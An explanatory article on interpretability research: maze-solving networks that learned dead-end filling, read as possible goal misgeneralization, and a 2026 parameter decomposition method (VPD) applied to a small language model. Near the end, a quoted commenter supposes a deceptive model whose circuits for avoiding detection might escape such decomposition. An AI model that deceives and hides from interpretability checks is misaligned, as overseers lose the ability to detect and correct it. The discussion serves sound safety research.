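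With 3,000 passes, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99 pixels, or 50×50 cells. PI-Net did nearly as well on smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59 pixels.

The fixed-point explanation did not hold for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues ran the networks for 3,400 passes and examined the last 400 states with topological data analysis, which counts the separate clusters the states form and the loops they trace. PI-Net always settled on a single point. DT-Net usually alternated between two points, in 79 of 100 mazes at the smallest size and at least 88 of 100 at every larger size they tabulated. Sometimes it alternated between two loops. It still solved the mazes, presumably because all the states it visited translated into the same correct picture. A common stopping rule, which runs such a network until its state no longer changes, would never stop DT-Net.

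The authors concluded that the type of convergence didn't seem to matter, but that may be specific to the networks they tested. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026), a newer network keeps looping on one maze, and its answer switches between right and wrong. Inui and colleagues averaged the outputs over many passes instead of using the last one, which made the answers more stable and, in many settings, more accurate.

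### Right answers from the wrong rule

Accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net when the start could be any cell, including one with several open neighbours. Some randomly chosen starts are still dead ends, which DT-Net solves, so it must have failed on more than 28% of the mazes whose start had several open neighbours. More passes did not help, and accuracy fell further with each additional open neighbour. The mistakes were often in or next to the start cell, but sometimes large pieces of the path were missing.

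Loops reduced accuracy far more. It dropped rapidly as percolation rose above zero, and running DT-Net for more than 30 passes made no difference. The network's wrong answers still contained the loops, as happens with dead-end filling, which repeatedly removes dead ends. One of the maze team's 2023 hypotheses described this method.

Dead-end filling solves the nine-cell maze as it stands, but removing the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) creates a loop. The shortest path then goes straight down from the start. Because (1,0) is no longer a dead end, the method removes only (0,2). The remaining eight cells form a ring through the start and the target, so the result contains both routes between them, not only the shortest.

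Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, all with dead-end starts. DT-Net gave exactly the same output in 98.8% of them. The mazes with loops are the stronger evidence of similarity, because DT-Net made the same mistakes on them as dead-end filling, whereas any solver that gets a maze without loops right agrees with dead-end filling. PI-Net's answers often looked similar but had pieces missing, so its rate of exact agreement was low.

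Even so, DT-Net had not fully learned dead-end filling. The method works when the start has several neighbours, as the nine-cell maze shows, but DT-Net often failed on such mazes. The comparison also covers only outputs, so it doesn't show that the network removes dead ends step by step. Spies and colleagues intervened on the internal states of their transformers, but this study did not do so with DT-Net.

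The authors connect the failures on loops to goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one on its training data but not elsewhere. "Find the shortest path" and "remove all the dead ends" produce the same picture for every maze in DT-Net's training set, so training could not favour either rule, and the network seems to have learned the simpler one. Ivanitskiy had planned to measure this kind of failure in the third experiment of his 2023 proposal.

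Goal misgeneralization is a reasonable explanation for the loops, since DT-Net competently does the wrong thing. It doesn't explain the failures with unfamiliar starts, where both rules give the right answer and the network still gets it wrong. The word "goal" is also loose here, because nothing in the study shows that DT-Net represents a goal or searches for a way to reach it. The result is therefore not evidence of a mesa-optimizer. The paper says only that goal misgeneralization "may be the cause".

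If the training data did not separate the two rules, adding loops to it should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different amounts of percolation. They replaced PI-Net with a simpler implicit network, IT-Net, because they had trouble adapting PI-Net's training code. Raising percolation from 0 to just 0.01 produced a surprising jump in overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. A loop-free 5×5 maze has 16 walls between neighbouring cells, so at this setting about 15% of the mazes would have at least one loop, which is more than the tiny share that Knutson and colleagues describe.

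As percolation in the training mazes increased, the networks did better overall on the test mazes, most of which had loops, but became worse at scaling up to larger mazes. DT-Net trained only on loop-free mazes could solve much larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The retrained networks' answers also no longer matched those of dead-end filling or any other algorithm the researchers could identify. DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well despite their different designs, which suggests that the variety of the training data mattered more than the choice of network.

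## Work on decomposing a language model's parameters, 2026

In 2026 Ivanitskiy's published work moved from mazes to language. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published on 5 May, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple parts and studied what they do. Ivanitskiy is the sixth of the paper's eight authors. Four of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Ivanitskiy, Bart Bussmann and Nathan Hu took part as fellows of MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, after which some fellows stay on for 6 to 12 months in London. The affiliation therefore shows where Ivanitskiy did this work, but not where he has worked since.

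Ivanitskiy worked on the step that groups the parts into larger units. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Lucius Bushnaq devised the first version of the grouping algorithm, and Ivanitskiy developed it further with input from Hu, Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey. He also wrote the first draft of the section on grouping. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the grouping in their analyses because the individual parts were usually clear enough, so the paper's main results are mostly the work of Ivanitskiy's co-authors.

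### Splitting the weights

The sparse autoencoders in the maze work found the map in the network's internal vectors, but not how the weights use it. Parameter decomposition takes apart the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method, APD, in January 2025. It cost too much to run and was too sensitive to its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a replacement, SPD, that June. The 2026 method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. (The V comes from the middle of "adversarial", because APD already had another meaning.)

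A network's weights form matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. VPD writes each matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top + \Delta^l.$$

Every term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, which means that two vectors are enough to specify it. $V_c$ determines what the part reads from its input and $U_c$ determines what it writes to the output. $\Delta^l$ is the remainder, which training keeps small. Here is a case with two parts and no remainder:

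$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Given the input $(1,0)$, the first part writes $(3,6)$ and the second writes nothing. Given $(1,-3)$, the first part reads $3-3=0$ and writes nothing, while the second writes $(-3,0)$. If the network only received these two inputs, it would need only one part for each input. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would also give rank-one parts with the right sum, but then $(1,-3)$ would need both parts. VPD looks for splits in which each input needs as few parts as possible.

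A second network predicts, for each part and each token position, a causal importance $g$ between 0 (not needed) and 1 (needed). Training adjusts the parts and this network together and penalises high values of $g$. VPD also introduces a penalty on parts that are needed often, to break up those that do two unrelated jobs. The dimensions in the paper imply that the second network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

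These penalties alone would be easy to cheat. The method could invent a separate part for every training text and mark only that one as needed, which would produce the right outputs but reveal nothing about the original network. VPD therefore also requires that the unneeded parts make no difference, whether they are present, absent or partly present. During training it multiplies each part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

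and compares the model's output with the original. A part with $g=1$ always keeps its full strength, while a part with $g=0$ can have any strength. The invented parts would fail this test because those made for other texts would switch on and spoil the output.

SPD chose each $r$ at random. VPD does this too, but it adds an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the values of $r$ that damage the output most. For example, suppose that 50 supposedly unneeded parts each push some output up by 1 and another 50 each push it down by 1. Random strengths typically change the total by only about 3, because most of the errors cancel, but an adversary can change it by 50 by removing only the positive parts.

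But such small pushes can also be harmless noise that a decomposition need not capture, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness to the adversary. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so that it finds systematic faults rather than quirks of a single text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

### Grouping the parts

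Each part belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may use several matrices. The algorithm that Ivanitskiy worked on groups parts by looking for the shortest description of which ones the model needs. For $k$ groups, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of token positions that need group $i$ and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one parts in the group. The logarithm is the cost in bits of naming a group. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much a large group costs.

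For example, with 1,024 groups, naming one takes 10 bits. If two of the groups are single parts that the model needs at the same 100 positions, naming both at each position takes 2,000 bits in total. Merging them roughly halves this and adds no bits for size, since the model needed both parts anyway. If the model needed them at different positions, merging would save almost nothing on names, and every use of either part would bring in the other.

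The algorithm starts with each part in its own group and merges two groups at a time, usually choosing at random among the few merges that would leave the description shortest, to avoid getting stuck. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description. In the language model, one of the resulting groups, for left angle brackets, has parts in two attention layers.

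The algorithm considers only parts that the model needs at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms that pass information between positions. This is a serious gap for studying attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they did not choose $\alpha$ very carefully. On their MATS page, Sharkey and Bushnaq say they are not yet confident that their methods, which minimise description length, use the right "type of description".

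### Results on a small language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters. (MLP layers process each token position separately.) VPD could use up to 38,912 parts and used 9,972, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

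| Weights in use | Prediction error | Share of original training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, plus the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last two rows show that the "unneeded" parts still help the model somewhat, since it predicts better with random amounts of them than with none. A bigger weakness appears when an adversary searches for damaging removals. After 20 search steps, the outputs differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence is 40.2, not far from the 67.2 that results from setting all the decomposed matrices to zero.

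Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce a model's layers using many features, few of which are active at once. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD increased the prediction error less than standard transcoders did for the same number of active pieces, under three ways of counting them. But this comparison favours VPD because it learns to reproduce the model's final output, while standard transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's output.

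VPD's advantage disappeared when the team trained transcoders on the final output as well. The best of them raised the prediction error by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. In that test, each transcoder received clean vectors from the original model, as it had in training. When these transcoders instead received vectors containing the errors of earlier ones, they raised the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD did about as well as before. The transcoders' better score thus depended on conditions that matched their training, which makes VPD the more trustworthy account of what the layers do.

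VPD also avoids transcoders' tendency to split a general feature into several narrow ones as they get larger. In a per-layer transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match in a version eight times as large. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%.

Different runs of VPD do not find the same parts, though. The closest matching vectors had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.81 for standard per-layer transcoders. The authors are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Still, this inconsistency makes it harder to treat any one set of parts as the network's true mechanisms.

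The attention results are the most novel. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing the current token's query vector with key vectors from earlier tokens. Researchers have mostly studied one head at a time, although several heads can share a computation. Using VPD, the team found one query part in the model's second layer that is needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key part needed on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens in several of the layer's six heads. When the team removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had strongly attended there. Removing other query parts had no distinguishable effect. The same query part also combines with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text.

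To follow a whole prediction, the team used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A search without the adversary found six parts behind this prediction, which raised the probability to 0.895. They form two neat pathways, one that carries femaleness from "princess" and one that detects the verb and favours a pronoun. But when the adversary could vary the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, which held the probability at 0.443.

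The larger set had an advantage because it was trained against the same kind of adversary. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust small circuits tested only by removing everything else at once. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but the model uses many more to suppress other words.

### Editing the model by hand

Several parts in the third layer respond almost only to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The team kept one part's reading vector $V$ but replaced its writing vector $U$ with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model predicts a surprised face whenever it detects an emoticon, and its predictions after other colons are mostly unchanged.

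For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, the adapter disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Its training also relied on VPD, because the team used the emoticon part to find the examples.

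Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model has a few parts devoted to emoticons. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* makes the stronger claim that the edit demonstrates that VPD finds "real computational machinery". That is fair for this one part, but a single favourable case is weak evidence about the other 10,000 parts. The edit is a small example of the retargeting that Ivanitskiy hoped for in 2023, although the paper does not identify a search process or a goal.

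### Can the method scale?

Bushnaq, Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote in their LessWrong announcement of the paper that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". This looks optimistic given how easily the adversary breaks the current decomposition. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey write that scaling the method to large models takes vast compute and is "a costly and risky endeavor". They propose recovering only the parts that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component.

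Even after a full decomposition, researchers would still have to work out the calculation that connects the parts. The team's diagrams for the princess sentence only estimate how strongly one part influences another on a given text, so nobody could use them to compute the model's output.

A commenter on the LessWrong post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised the more fundamental objection that the method seems to rely on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. The commenter's examples were circuits for reasoning towards a desired outcome and for a deceptive character trying not to get caught. Such circuits might rarely be active on ordinary text, but be much more active after further training if they were driving dangerous deception.

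One of the authors replied that VPD can find parts that are active almost everywhere, as it did with attention to recent tokens, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. For example, if every input needed both parts of the two-part matrix above, splitting the matrix into columns would work just as well, and counting the needed parts would not favor either split. The author thought that VPD should work in theory for circuits that are often active but not always together, but did not know whether it could yet do so in practice.
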